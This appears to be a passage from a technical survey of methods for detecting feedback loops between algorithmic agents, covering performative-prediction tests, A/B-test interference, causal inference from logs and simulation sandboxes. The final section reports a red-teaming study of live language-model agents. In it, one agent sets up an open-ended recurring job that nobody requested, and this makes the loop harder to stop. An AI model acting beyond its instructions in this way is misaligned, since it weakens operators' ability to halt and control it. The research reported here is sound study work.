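The test also has to start before the system settles into a stable state, in which predictions no longer change the mix. This rules it out for loops that have been running for years. When the checkerboard handled only some of the cases and a working model handled the rest, detection began to fall once the model's share reached 25%, because the model had quickly pushed the stream into that state. With a model that guessed at random and caused no drift, the share could reach 75% before detection fell much.

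CheckerBoard also fails if outside shifts come more often than the swaps, or if one class is very rare. In tests on three real datasets with simulated drift, it detected the drift almost perfectly in the water-quality and loan data, except when the drift was weakest. It detected none in the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. The researchers knew of no dataset with confirmed performative drift, so nobody yet knows which of the simulated drift strengths are realistic.

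### Predictions by coin toss

Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), a newer test from the same group, needs no trained model, so an organisation can run it while still collecting data (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026, *Actions Have Consequences*). The organisation assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, acts on that prediction, and records the outcome. A chi-squared test then checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The predictions must be random because a good model predicts default for people who are likely to default anyway, so outcomes would differ between its two groups even if the predictions had no effect.

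Let α₀ and α₁ be the probabilities of a positive outcome after a prediction of 0 and of 1. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = χ² [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is 3.84 for a significance level of 5%. If the prediction changes the probability from 50% to 60%, N is about 190. If it changes it from 50% to 51%, N is about 19,200. Both figures are optimistic. The formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so about half of all trials of that size would miss the effect. Detecting it in 80% of trials takes roughly twice as many cases.

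However many cases a test uses, some effects are too small for it to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the settings where this happens *regions of indistinguishability*. With 10,000 cases per group and outcomes near 50%, the region covers every effect below about 1.4 percentage points. A report of a negative result should therefore state the smallest effect the test could have detected.

The case study uses data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of a page. It uses the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not noticeably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 9.4% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52.3% of samples of 100,000.

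OPAB also assumes that predictions affect everyone in roughly the same way. If a prediction helps half the cases and harms the other half equally, the effects cancel out and the test detects nothing. A positive result shows only that predictions change outcomes. For a loop to exist, those outcomes must also change the agent's later predictions, and for a cross-agent loop, the path must pass through another agent. Investigators could use OPAB to check one arrow in an interaction graph, then use other methods to look for the rest.

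### When two algorithms in a test learn from each other

Online companies constantly run randomised experiments such as A/B tests, in which some users get a new algorithm, the rest get the old one, and the company compares the two groups. These tests can hide feedback loops if both algorithms learn from the same data.

Suppose a new video recommender, tested against an old one, promotes recent uploads. Its users' clicks show which uploads are good. Both recommenders train on those clicks, so the old one begins to suggest the same videos. The old recommender now performs better than it would alone, which makes the new one look less useful than it is. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. It is a form of interference, where treating one unit in an experiment changes the outcomes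 of others. The two recommenders also form a cross-agent feedback loop inside one company, because each one's output alters the other's training data.

In the paper's mathematical model, if each algorithm's data is as useful to the other algorithm as to itself, the test overrates the algorithm that generates the less useful data. The paper compares three designs that reduce this bias.

| Design | How it separates the algorithms | New problem |
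|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomised | Similar users form a group, and each group gets one algorithm | Groups still overlap, and estimates are less precise |
| Data-diverted | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Both have less data, which may hurt one more than the other |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Each algorithm has its own users and its own items | Both have less data and fewer items to recommend |

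Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with four recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations. All three designs reduced this bias. In the setting they compared most closely, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. However, clustering didn't introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

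Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large commercial recommender that boosted recent content in some countries, covering 25% of the experiment. In countries without the boost, users also began to watch more recent content where their tastes were closer to those of users in the treated countries. In the treated countries, similarity to other treated countries made almost no difference. Leakage through shared training data would produce this pattern. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully rigorous, and similar countries might have changed together for other reasons.

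Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better in a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, give the example of a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. If the best company gets a bad first rating, the algorithm may never recommend it again, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of customers. But if the greedy algorithm shares ratings with a second algorithm that keeps trying different companies, it learns from those trials which company is best, and its total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The second algorithm looks worse because it makes the trials that both learn from, although it would do much better than the greedy one if each ran alone.

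The reversal happens when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better algorithm. Companies often don't know which case applies, so Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for tests that move users to the new algorithm in stages. If giving more users to the apparent winner lowers the average result across all users, the winner may have depended on the loser's data. They support the rule with proofs and simulations for a few simple algorithms, but haven't tried it on a live platform.

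The rule also helps find loops, because it uses the total as well as the difference between the two groups. A loop that affects both groups equally disappears from the difference. For example, if a shop tests a new pricing program on 5% of its products and a rival reacts to the shop's average price, the reaction affects the other 95% too, so comparing the two sets of products doesn't reveal it. If the reaction is proportional to the change in average price, it will be twenty times as large once the shop uses the program for all its products.

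### From a small trial to full deployment

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the gap between trial and deployment as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

where τ_exp(ρ) is the effect measured when a share ρ of users has the new algorithm, and τ* is the effect once everyone has it and the platform has settled. In a small trial, the old algorithm still shapes what most users see, what creators make and what the models learn from. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, argue that this usually makes a good new algorithm look worse than it is. A multiplayer game that the new algorithm recommends, for instance, may have too few players during the trial to be any fun.

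The paper describes two live cases. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, in both phases of its release. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to ranking algorithms showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones after. The paper gives no effect sizes, and other changes on the platform could have contributed, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

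Both cases turned out well, but the same gap can hide harm. If a loop strengthens as more users join, a system may be stable in a trial on 1% of users and unstable at full scale. Zheng and Zhao recommend training each algorithm only on its own group's data, running one stage of the trial with users split evenly, and checking after launch whether the effect has changed. The stages matter most for detecting loops, because an effect that grows with the share of users suggests feedback through the shared environment. An effect that stays constant gives some reassurance, at least up to the largest share tested.

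*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest measurement of interference in a live market. For eight days in 2024, the video platform Weixin Channels randomly divided its viewers and creators into three separate worlds, with about a million videos in total. In one world, the new promotion algorithm scored half of the creators' videos and the old one scored the rest. Another world used only the new algorithm and the third used only the old one, so the two algorithms never competed there, and the difference between those two worlds served as the benchmark.

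In the mixed world, the videos scored by the new algorithm received 56% of views instead of the expected 50%, because they displaced the others. They also reached different kinds of viewers. For one measure of engagement, the usual comparison showed a significant benefit from the new algorithm, while the benchmark showed significant harm. A company that relied on the usual comparison would have launched the worse algorithm. Zhan and colleagues also modeled how the ranking system chooses between competing videos and used the model to correct the estimate from the mixed world. The corrected results were close to the benchmark on all three outcomes, but the correction requires knowledge of the ranking system that an outside investigator would rarely have.

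### The costs of randomising

A slightly wrong book price does little harm, but deciding who gets a loan or treatment by coin toss can do a lot. CheckerBoard and OPAB both require decisions that the operator knows to be wrong for some people. Wager and colleagues' method is gentler, because small noise changes a yes-or-no decision only for cases near the cutoff, where the model's prediction is least certain, but the result then applies mainly to those cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that in fields where effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless some method without interventions can detect the effects.

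In a strong loop, the added noise builds up. If the cross-effects in the two-agent example are 0.45, disturbances fade by only about 5% a round. If agent 1 adds noise of 0.1 every round, the noise accumulates until the agent's output varies by about 0.18. If the cross-effects are 0.6, the noise grows without limit, like any other disturbance. An operator should therefore start with very small noise for a few rounds and set a limit on the agent's outputs in advance, even though this makes the estimate less precise.

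Slow loops take a long time to detect, and a larger sample doesn't shorten the test. If a model retrains once a year, a two-round test takes two years, however many outputs the operator perturbs. By then a rival may have replaced its model, and the measured slope would apply to a loop that no longer exists. For language models that learn from one another's text, a watermark already provides the noise, but the test takes just as long.

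Separating the parts of a market also has drawbacks, and Zhan and colleagues list three for their divided platform. Each part has too little data if hundreds of other experiments need their own divisions, viewers and creators have fewer matches to choose from, and engineers have to maintain parallel versions of the system. Weixin could divide its market because it controlled the whole platform, but a company can't assign its competitors' customers to separate markets.

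Competitors would therefore have to add noise at the same time, which none of these studies tests. They would need independent random numbers, matching time stamps and an agreement not to change their programs during the trial. Companies that exchange pricing data also risk suspicion of collusion. A neutral body could reduce that risk by collecting the noise values after the trial and returning only the slopes, but a company that profits from a loop has little reason to join. If one operator refuses, the others can still perturb their own outputs and look for an unexplained excess, though they can't prove which route it took. If nobody will add noise, investigators have to search existing logs for natural experiments, such as an outage that took one agent offline for a day.

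## Inferring influence from logs when no experiment is possible

A lender's log might contain each borrower's details, the default risk a model predicted, and whether the borrower later defaulted. Borrowers with a high predicted risk pay more interest and default more often. Some of those who default would have done so on any terms, while others default because the interest was high. If the prediction is a fixed function of the logged details, the log can't show how many belong to each group, even if it covers every loan the lender has made.

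Suppose the model computes ŷ = 2x from a single feature x, and the true outcome is y = x + 0.5ŷ. Every record then satisfies y = 2x. The records would look the same if y = ŷ, with the feature affecting the outcome only through the prediction, or if y = 2x, with the prediction having no effect. These three explanations imply different outcomes only if someone changes the model, and the log contains no records from a changed model.

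Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the problem arises for every fixed prediction function unless the analyst assumes more about how the effects work. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. To measure the effect of a prediction, an analyst has to compare two values of ŷ at the same x, and a fixed function produces only one. Two pricing agents pose the same difficulty. If agent A's price depends only on the wholesale cost, and agent B can see that cost too, B's next price may be a response to A or to the cost.

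### When an ordinary log is enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the effect can be estimated from a log. The simplest is randomness that already exists for some other reason. A company may add noise to its published predictions to protect people's privacy, and the log then contains similar people who received different predictions. This noise serves as the randomised perturbation of the previous methods, without anyone having to run an experiment. If the noise has a limited range, though, the log supports conclusions only about new models whose predictions stay within that range.

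Language-model agents may often meet this condition, because they usually pick each word at random according to a set of probabilities. If an operator logs those probabilities, an investigator can separate the part of an output that the prompt determined from the part that was due to chance, and check whether other agents later responded to the chance part. This extends the result of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues to a case they did not test.

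It also helps if the prediction function is more complicated than the features' direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the direct effect is linear but the model's predictions are not: ŷ = x² + x, and y = 2x + 0.5ŷ. The logged data then follow y = 2.5x + 0.5x². Because the direct effect is linear, the whole x² term must come from the prediction, so each unit of ŷ adds 0.5 to y. Subtracting 0.5ŷ leaves the direct effect, 2x. Modern models are usually complicated enough for this, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the direct effect is linear. If the direct effect were 2.5x + 0.5x², the same log would be consistent with a prediction that has no effect.

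The third condition is that predictions come in discrete steps. If a bank approves everyone who scores 600 or more, applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly identical but receive different decisions, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 600 is the effect of the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works well near the cutoff, but to apply the result to an applicant at 750, the analyst has to assume that the decision would have the same effect there as at 600.

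Mendler-Dünner and colleagues checked all three conditions on US census data with 200,000 training records and a simulated effect of predictions on income. They trained a second model to forecast the outcome from the features and the logged prediction, then tested it on data generated under a different predictor. When the original predictor was linear and noise-free, including the logged prediction made the forecasts worse, because the second model attributed the whole outcome to it. When they added even a little noise, used a nonlinear predictor or rounded the predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. These results are encouraging for the statistical method, but the researchers chose the form of the simulated effect and gave the second model the right form to fit.

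The analysis also assumes no interference between cases. That assumption fails almost by definition when agents compete, since a price cut on one product can change the sales of every similar product. An investigator could treat each local market, rather than each product, as one case, but would then have far fewer cases.

These methods require a record of the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets seldom include one. Detecting a loop between agents would require at least a dated log of each agent's inputs and outputs.

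### Shocks from outside

Repeated interaction offers another way to get two different outputs for the same inputs. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask how far a platform steers what people consume, when the platform responds to consumption by a fixed rule. Their model has two equations:

x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

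Here x is what people consume, along with anything else that affects consumption; u is the platform's action, such as how many videos of some type it recommends; and ξ is an outside shock. Steerability is the change in average consumption from setting the previous action to u′ instead of u.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rise in Bitcoin's price, which leads more people to watch cryptocurrency videos whatever the platform recommends. Suppose a platform sets each week's recommendations to half of that week's viewing hours plus half of the previous week's recommendations. Two viewers both watch 10 hours this week, but one had 8 recommendations last week, after a burst of interest, and the other had 4. The platform now gives them 9 and 7. Their viewing is the same but their recommendations differ, a comparison that a fixed rule normally prevents. If, across many such pairs, the viewer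 with more recommendations watches an average of one hour more the following week, each recommendation adds half an hour of viewing.

The comparison needs shocks in two successive periods. The first makes the earlier recommendations differ, and the second varies current viewing independently of those recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that one shock is generally not enough if the auditor sees only the latest step. In a linear model, one shock can be enough if the auditor has a longer record. The platform must also respond to what people watch, and its past actions must partly shape its current ones, because a platform with no memory would have given both viewers the same recommendations.

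The method assumes that only the most recent period matters. Adjusting for a longer history protects against hidden influences but leaves fewer usable comparisons. The paper shows this loss of comparisons with data on avocado prices and sales in the United States from 2015 to 2018. When the researchers adjusted for one past period, they could compare high and low prices in every situation that occurred, and they estimated that a high price lowered the logarithm of sales by 0.16, or sales by about 15%. When they adjusted for nine past periods, 73 of the 145 situations had no high-price case to compare.

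One-period memory may be realistic for a program that reprices every hour, but it is harder to defend for a model that trains on several years of data. The state x must also include whatever rival platforms do, and an outside auditor rarely has their logs. If a rival's recommender reacts to the same Bitcoin surge, the estimate for the first platform will include some of the rival's effect on viewing.

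Performative power extends steerability from one action to everything that a firm could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

For each action f that the firm could take, the formula averages how far the data z(u) of each participant u would move. P is the largest of these averages, so it is at least as large as the average effect of any single action. The paper's example comes from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view. The usual click rate in the second slot was 0.0233, so the move alone raised it by 21%. This calculation again assumes that one viewer's adverts don't affect another viewer's clicks.

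According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), predictions can improve because the model learns what people do or because it steers people towards what it predicted. Rising accuracy in a company's logs is consistent with either, and the operator would probably count both as success.

In an interaction graph, a firm with little performative power has only weak arrows to the participants it serves. But measuring each firm's power separately can miss the influence firms have together. In one model in *Performative Power*, two firms offer equally good services, and each has zero power at equilibrium because participants would leave a firm that demanded more of them. If both firms raised their demands at once, participants would have no better alternative and would presumably adapt.

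### Whether one agent's past predicts another's

An investigator who has only two series of outputs, with no model of how the agents work, usually starts by asking whether one series helps to predict the other. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, explain the standard definition, which the economist Clive Granger popularised in 1969. A series X *Granger-causes* a series Y if two conditions hold. X's past must reduce the error in predicting Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past achieves:

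Var(Y(t+1) | past of X and Y) < Var(Y(t+1) | past of Y)

X's past must still improve the prediction of Y after the analyst adds the past of every other available series. To test this, the analyst fits one regression with X's past and one without it, then checks whether the first fits significantly better.

Transfer entropy replaces the variance with entropy H, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and so can also detect relationships that aren't linear:

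T(X→Y) = H(Y(t+1) | past of Y) − H(Y(t+1) | past of X and Y)

Both measures test whether one agent's past helps predict another's output, which can happen even when neither influences the other. Suppose a news signal N, drawn independently each period with a variance of 1, reaches agent A after one step and agent B after two. Each agent's output is the signal plus its own noise, with a variance of 0.25, and neither agent reads the other. B's past doesn't help predict its next output, so the prediction error has a variance of 1.25. But A's latest output already reflects the news that B is about to receive. Adding A's past to the prediction cuts the error variance to 0.45, and the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.74 bits. Any reasonable test would report a strong link from A to B, although switching A off wouldn't change B's output.

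If the log includes the news, the false arrow disappears, because A's output then adds no information. An imperfect record of the news isn't enough. If the investigator's copy has an error variance of 0.25, adding A's past still lowers the variance of the error in predicting B from 0.45 to 0.36. If a second type of news reaches B before A, the test shows an arrow in each direction, and the investigator reports a loop between two agents that have no contact.

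The test can also miss real loops. While the two booksellers' prices for *The Making of a Fly* were climbing, each price was exactly 1.268 times its own previous value. Each seller's past prices predicted its next one perfectly, so adding the rival's could not improve the prediction, and both Granger causality and transfer entropy would have been zero. The crash gave better evidence of influence, because bordeebook's own history predicted another rise of 27%, but its price followed profnath's down.

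Butler and colleagues describe a different failure in systems without noise. In their example, X drives Y and Y has no effect on X, but two successive values of Y are enough to calculate X exactly. A Granger test would therefore indicate that Y influences X. Convergent cross mapping, which is designed for such systems, uses the ability to reconstruct X from Y as evidence that X drives Y. But if X drives Y strongly enough, cross mapping also indicates influence in both directions, so both methods can make one-way influence look like a loop.

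### Shared models, coarse clocks and missing agents

Many agents run on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for their own products. Two agents with the same model will often respond alike to the same event. If one checks the news every minute and the other every hour, the faster one's output will predict the slower one's, even if neither influences the other. An update to the shared model can have the same effect if it reaches one company a day earlier.

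Logging the model version lets the investigator exclude the effect of updates by looking only at periods when neither agent's version changed. It doesn't remove the similar reactions that come from sharing a model. A better check would be to run an unmodified copy of the shared model on A's inputs and subtract its output from A's, which leaves what is specific to A. If that remainder still predicts B's behaviour, the shared model is a less likely explanation, although the two companies may have adapted it in similar ways.

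Coarse time stamps make influence harder to infer even when the log includes every agent. If the cross-effects in the two-agent matrix are 0.45 instead of 0.6, disturbances fade by 5% a round. If those agents act hourly but the log keeps one record a day, all four effects shrink to about 0.15 over the 24 rounds between records, so an agent's effect on itself looks the same as its effect on the other. Two agents that ignored each other and followed the same slowly changing demand could leave a very similar record. Butler and colleagues warn that coarse sampling can make a delayed effect look simultaneous and hide its direction. They cite a proof that data sampled too slowly can be consistent with several causal structures.

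Most methods also assume that no unobserved process affects two of the observed ones, an assumption that Butler and colleagues call entirely untestable. Some newer methods relax it. LPCMCI, for example, can connect two series with a two-headed arrow, which means that a hidden common cause links them, but it doesn't identify that cause. It also needs much more computation, so investigators can use it only on fairly small systems. In a market where some agents belong to unidentified companies, investigators often can't justify a more specific result than a two-headed arrow.

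Most methods for inferring influence without an experiment perform poorly on CausalRivers, a benchmark of real measurements in which the true links are known, and Butler and colleagues don't know whether better methods can fix this. A causal link inferred from logs alone is best treated as a reason to look for stronger evidence, such as a natural experiment.

### Comparing both, either and neither

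Sometimes history supplies periods or places with both agents, with only one, and with neither. An investigator can then calculate an interaction contrast:

I = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

If the agents' effects add up, I is zero. Any other value means that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, a difference that single-system audits miss.

The best-known evidence of this type comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a federal transparency unit. This gives researchers a detailed record of nearly the whole market. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Pricing software was widely available to stations by mid-2017, but no public list showed which of them used it.

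The economists inferred adoption from the prices. For each station, they looked for sudden shifts in how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many of the shifts occurred around the middle of 2017, which supports the method.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, and may have been about to raise their margins anyway. The economists therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that influences whether a station adopts but should affect its margin in no other way. In the 2020 version, adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted but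 rose by 28% if both did. The interaction contrast is therefore 28 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 28 percentage points, which is the entire effect. In the published article, margins in markets with three stations likewise rose only if all three adopted.

An auditor who tested one station's software against a rival without it would have found no effect on margins. The study is therefore the strongest real-world case of a problem that exists only between systems. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, so even an auditor who watched the right pair of stations for six months would have seen no increase. The economists interpret the delay as the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, but it could also be explained by managers slowly learning how to set up their software.

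The weakest step is inferring which stations adopted the software. Random errors would make the effect look too small. If a fifth of the apparent adopters had no software, only 64% of the apparent two-adopter markets would be genuine, and a measured rise of 28% would imply a true rise of about 44%. Non-random errors are more worrying, because the method selects stations whose pricing changed abruptly, and some of them may have changed their pricing strategy without buying software. Headquarters may also have introduced other policies along with the software, which would undermine the instrument. The lack of any effect at stations without competitors is evidence against a general rise in a brand's prices, but not against a policy aimed at competitive areas.

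Even a correct contrast doesn't prove that influence runs in both directions. Suppose agent A invents a claim and agent B's website copies whatever A writes. The claim appears on B's site only if both agents run, so the contrast is positive, but B has no effect on A. At petrol stations, a two-way path is likely because pricing programs typically read local rivals' prices. But if both stations bought the same software from one supplier, the supplier's design could explain part of the rise.

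The contrast also depends on the unit of measurement. If each adoption raised a margin of 10 cents by 10%, two adoptions would raise it to 12.1 cents. The contrast would then be 0.1 cents, but it would be zero on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage increases are the same size. This problem doesn't arise in the German data because one adopter alone had no effect on either scale.

### Outages, releases and staggered adoption

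When one agent has an outage, investigators can observe the other in the real market under conditions close to those of a single-system audit. With cross-effects of 0.45, 39% of a disturbance to agent 1 remains after five rounds if agent 2 is running, but only 3% remains if agent 2 is offline and its output stays at the normal value. Investigators could detect this difference if they found enough small disturbances both during and outside outages.

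In a real outage, agent 2's last price may stay on display and keep pushing agent 1 in one direction, or a simple backup rule may take over. Systems also tend to fail when traffic is heavy, and prices behave unusually then even without an outage. If both agents use the same cloud provider, they may go down together. The most useful outages affect only one operator and have a technical cause unrelated to the market, such as an expired security certificate.

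Investigators can use model releases to infer influence from logs. A vendor chooses the release date for its own reasons, so no single customer's prices or search results explain the timing. But if every customer receives the new model on the same day, the release is a common cause that can make their agents change together even if they don't influence one another. Investigators therefore need some agents to change while others stay the same, as happens when a vendor introduces a model region by region. They can then check whether agents still on the old model respond, and whether they respond more where they have more contact with the changed agents.

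Staggered adoption, as at the petrol stations, provides many such comparisons, but a long delay before adoption affects margins can reverse the result. Suppose two stations in one town adopted in January 2017 and two in another town adopted in January 2018, with margins in each town rising by 28% after exactly a year. An analyst who used the first town as the comparison for the second during 2018 would see margins jump in the first and stay flat in the second, and would estimate that adoption lowered margins by 28 percentage points. Comparing new adopters only with places that haven't yet adopted avoids this error, as long as enough remain.

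### Why a loop may have no single responsible agent

Investigators who find a harmful change usually want to know who caused it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for systems inside one organisation. Engineers draw a causal map of the data pipeline, the models, the decisions and the outside world. A mechanism in this map is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes. When an alarm shows that a variable has shifted, the engineers compare this week's data with last week's and ask which mechanism changed. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave and chooses offers for them. A shift in the ranking of offers might come from a failed data job, a new outreach policy or a real change in customers' behaviour.

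Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide a shift among the mechanisms that may have caused it. An analyst swaps in this week's mechanisms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each swap adds to the shift. If the method attributes the shift to customer activity itself and none of that activity's known causes explains it, Leest and colleagues label the result "cannot determine". An investigation of a loop through a competitor would often end with that label, because the map doesn't include the competitor. The paper illustrates the procedure with invented scenarios and doesn't test it on a real system.

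A larger map wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the procedure looks for a mechanism that changed, and a loop can amplify a disturbance while every mechanism stays the same. On the day the book cost $3.5 million, each bookseller used the same rules as the day before. Comparing the two days would show that prices had risen by 27% but that neither program had changed.

The alternative is to compare the outcome with and without each agent. At the petrol stations, neither station's adoption of the software changed the margin on its own, but both together raised it by 28%, so the Shapley value assigns 14 points to each station. If either station dropped the software, however, the whole rise would presumably disappear. This comparison therefore attributes all 28 points to each station, or 56 in total. The equal split is a reasonable convention for sharing a fine, but it doesn't describe two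 separate 14-point effects that anyone could observe.

Shapley shares also depend on what the analyst treats as normal. On a logarithmic scale, the booksellers' two pricing factors add up to the growth rate of their prices. If normal behaviour is to match the rival's price exactly, bordeebook's markup accounts for slightly more than 100% of the growth, because profnath's tiny discount reduced it. If normal behaviour is to undercut the rival by 30%, neither seller did so, and profnath's share becomes 37%. The analyst can't determine from the price logs which standard is right.

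Newer statistical work on several learners addresses a different question. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, show how to calculate confidence intervals for the models on which a group of learners will settle. They give the example of several banks, where one bank's stricter lending sends applicants to the others. In each round, every learner draws a sample of data produced under the models currently in use and retrains on it. The uncertainty then has two sources, the new sample and the errors inherited from the previous round. With a single parameter, this is

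Vₜ = S + J²Vₜ₋₁

where S is the variance from new sampling and J is how far the retrained model moves when the previous one moves by one unit. With J at 0.5, the variance settles at 1.3 times S. With J at 0.95, it settles at about 10 times S, so estimates become much less certain as a loop approaches the point of instability. The theory also requires a condition that guarantees the learners will settle, which rules out the amplifying loops that investigators most want to study. It estimates where the group ends up, without dividing responsibility among its members.

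Investigators may do better to ask who could have stopped the loop. Either bookseller could have stopped the price climb without the other's agreement. Bordeebook could have cut its markup from 27% to below 0.17%, or profnath could have undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

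## Testing populations of agents in simulation

In a simulation, an investigator can remove any agent from a market, replay the same period and compare the two versions. A real outage shows how the market behaves without an agent only if the right agent happens to fail at a quiet moment. Investigators usually run these simulations in a sandbox, a contained test environment that lets several agents interact and logs every exchange.

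### Building a sandbox

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic cycle for one system and its environment. The environment has a state, such as the credit scores of everyone who may apply for a loan. The system receives part of that state as input and makes decisions, and a partly random rule then changes the state. For example, if the bank refuses an applicant, they may apply elsewhere and lose points for each new credit check. The model can stay fixed or retrain on the changed data. The simulation saves the inputs, outputs and state at every step.

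With several agents, the investigator must also decide which agents can contact which others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulated market from Microsoft in which customer and business agents run as separate programs and communicate through a central server. The agents can search, send messages, check for new ones, propose orders and pay. Because all exchanges pass through the server, the investigator can record them in one log and block messages from any agent to any other.

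The investigator also has to specify what an agent keeps from one round to the next, when it retrains, and whose output goes into its training data. An agent that starts every round with an empty memory can't carry an error forward, so a sandbox that resets its agents between rounds may remove the loop the investigator is looking for.

A single run is weak evidence when chance affects the outcome. FairSense repeats the simulation for each setting until 1.96s/(m√n) is below 0.05, where m is the average result, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs. If s is a tenth of m, 16 runs are enough. If s is half of m, it takes 385 runs, which require little compute for a pricing rule but a lot for a market of language models.

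### Cutting one link

Isolating a feedback loop requires three runs. In the first, the investigator runs the full population undisturbed and records everything. In the second, the investigator uses the same random numbers but introduces a small error into agent 1's output in one round. The third run repeats the second, except that agent 1 receives the messages agent 2 sent in the first run instead of agent 2's live messages. This cuts the link from agent 2 to agent 1 without making agent 1 react to a sudden lack of messages.

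In the two-agent matrix with cross-effects of 0.6, an error of 1 in agent 1 leaves both agents off by 1.30 after ten rounds. If the link from agent 2 back to agent 1 is cut, agent 1 is off by only 0.001 and agent 2 by 0.012. Almost all of the error in the first case therefore depends on that link.

In one-way contagion, where agent 2 merely copies agent 1's mistakes, cutting the return link changes nothing for agent 1, however badly agent 2 goes wrong. Comparing agent 1's behavior with and without that link therefore distinguishes a loop from one-way contagion. Freezing agent 2 also stops the loop, but it hides the contagion, because a frozen agent can't go wrong. With twenty agents, an investigator could start by freezing each one in turn, which takes twenty runs, and then cut individual links only around the agents whose freezing changes the outcome. This shortcut can miss a loop that has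 two parallel routes, since freezing an agent on one route leaves the other open.

Using the same random numbers in both runs of a pair greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.95, one pair is as informative as twenty pairs run with independent random numbers. However, each source of chance needs its own sequence of numbers. If all the agents draw from one sequence, one extra draw by any agent changes every later draw for the others.

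Comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one is less reliable with language models, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently on another day, and one changed word can alter everything after it. The investigator should therefore run the undisturbed version twice. If those two runs differ as much as the disturbed and undisturbed runs do, the experiment provides no evidence about the disturbance's effect.

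After finding a loop, the investigator varies the share of adopters, the mix of models and the delays. Testing one setting isn't enough, because agents that settle in that setting can become unstable when their combined influence grows, as in Piliouras and Yu's model, or when a delay gets longer.

### Nine days of messages

Some experimenters use live agents with real tools. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six language-model agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory files, and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

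Early on, two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. The owner had mistaken this for a loop between the two agents, even though the whole exchange took place on the team's own server.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. In one attempt, an agent called Flux treated its own earlier messages as those of a second Flux and began posting its source code for comparison, but the loop ended after about six minutes. In a successful attempt, a researcher told Flux and an agent called Ash to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents moved on from the opening question to designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up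 a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

This is a cross-agent feedback loop, since each agent's output became the other's next input, but it isn't evidence of amplification. The total comes to fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, and Shapira and colleagues don't report that the exchange sped up or that an error in it grew. The researchers created the loop through their instructions, but they didn't ask for the recurring job, which made the loop harder to stop.

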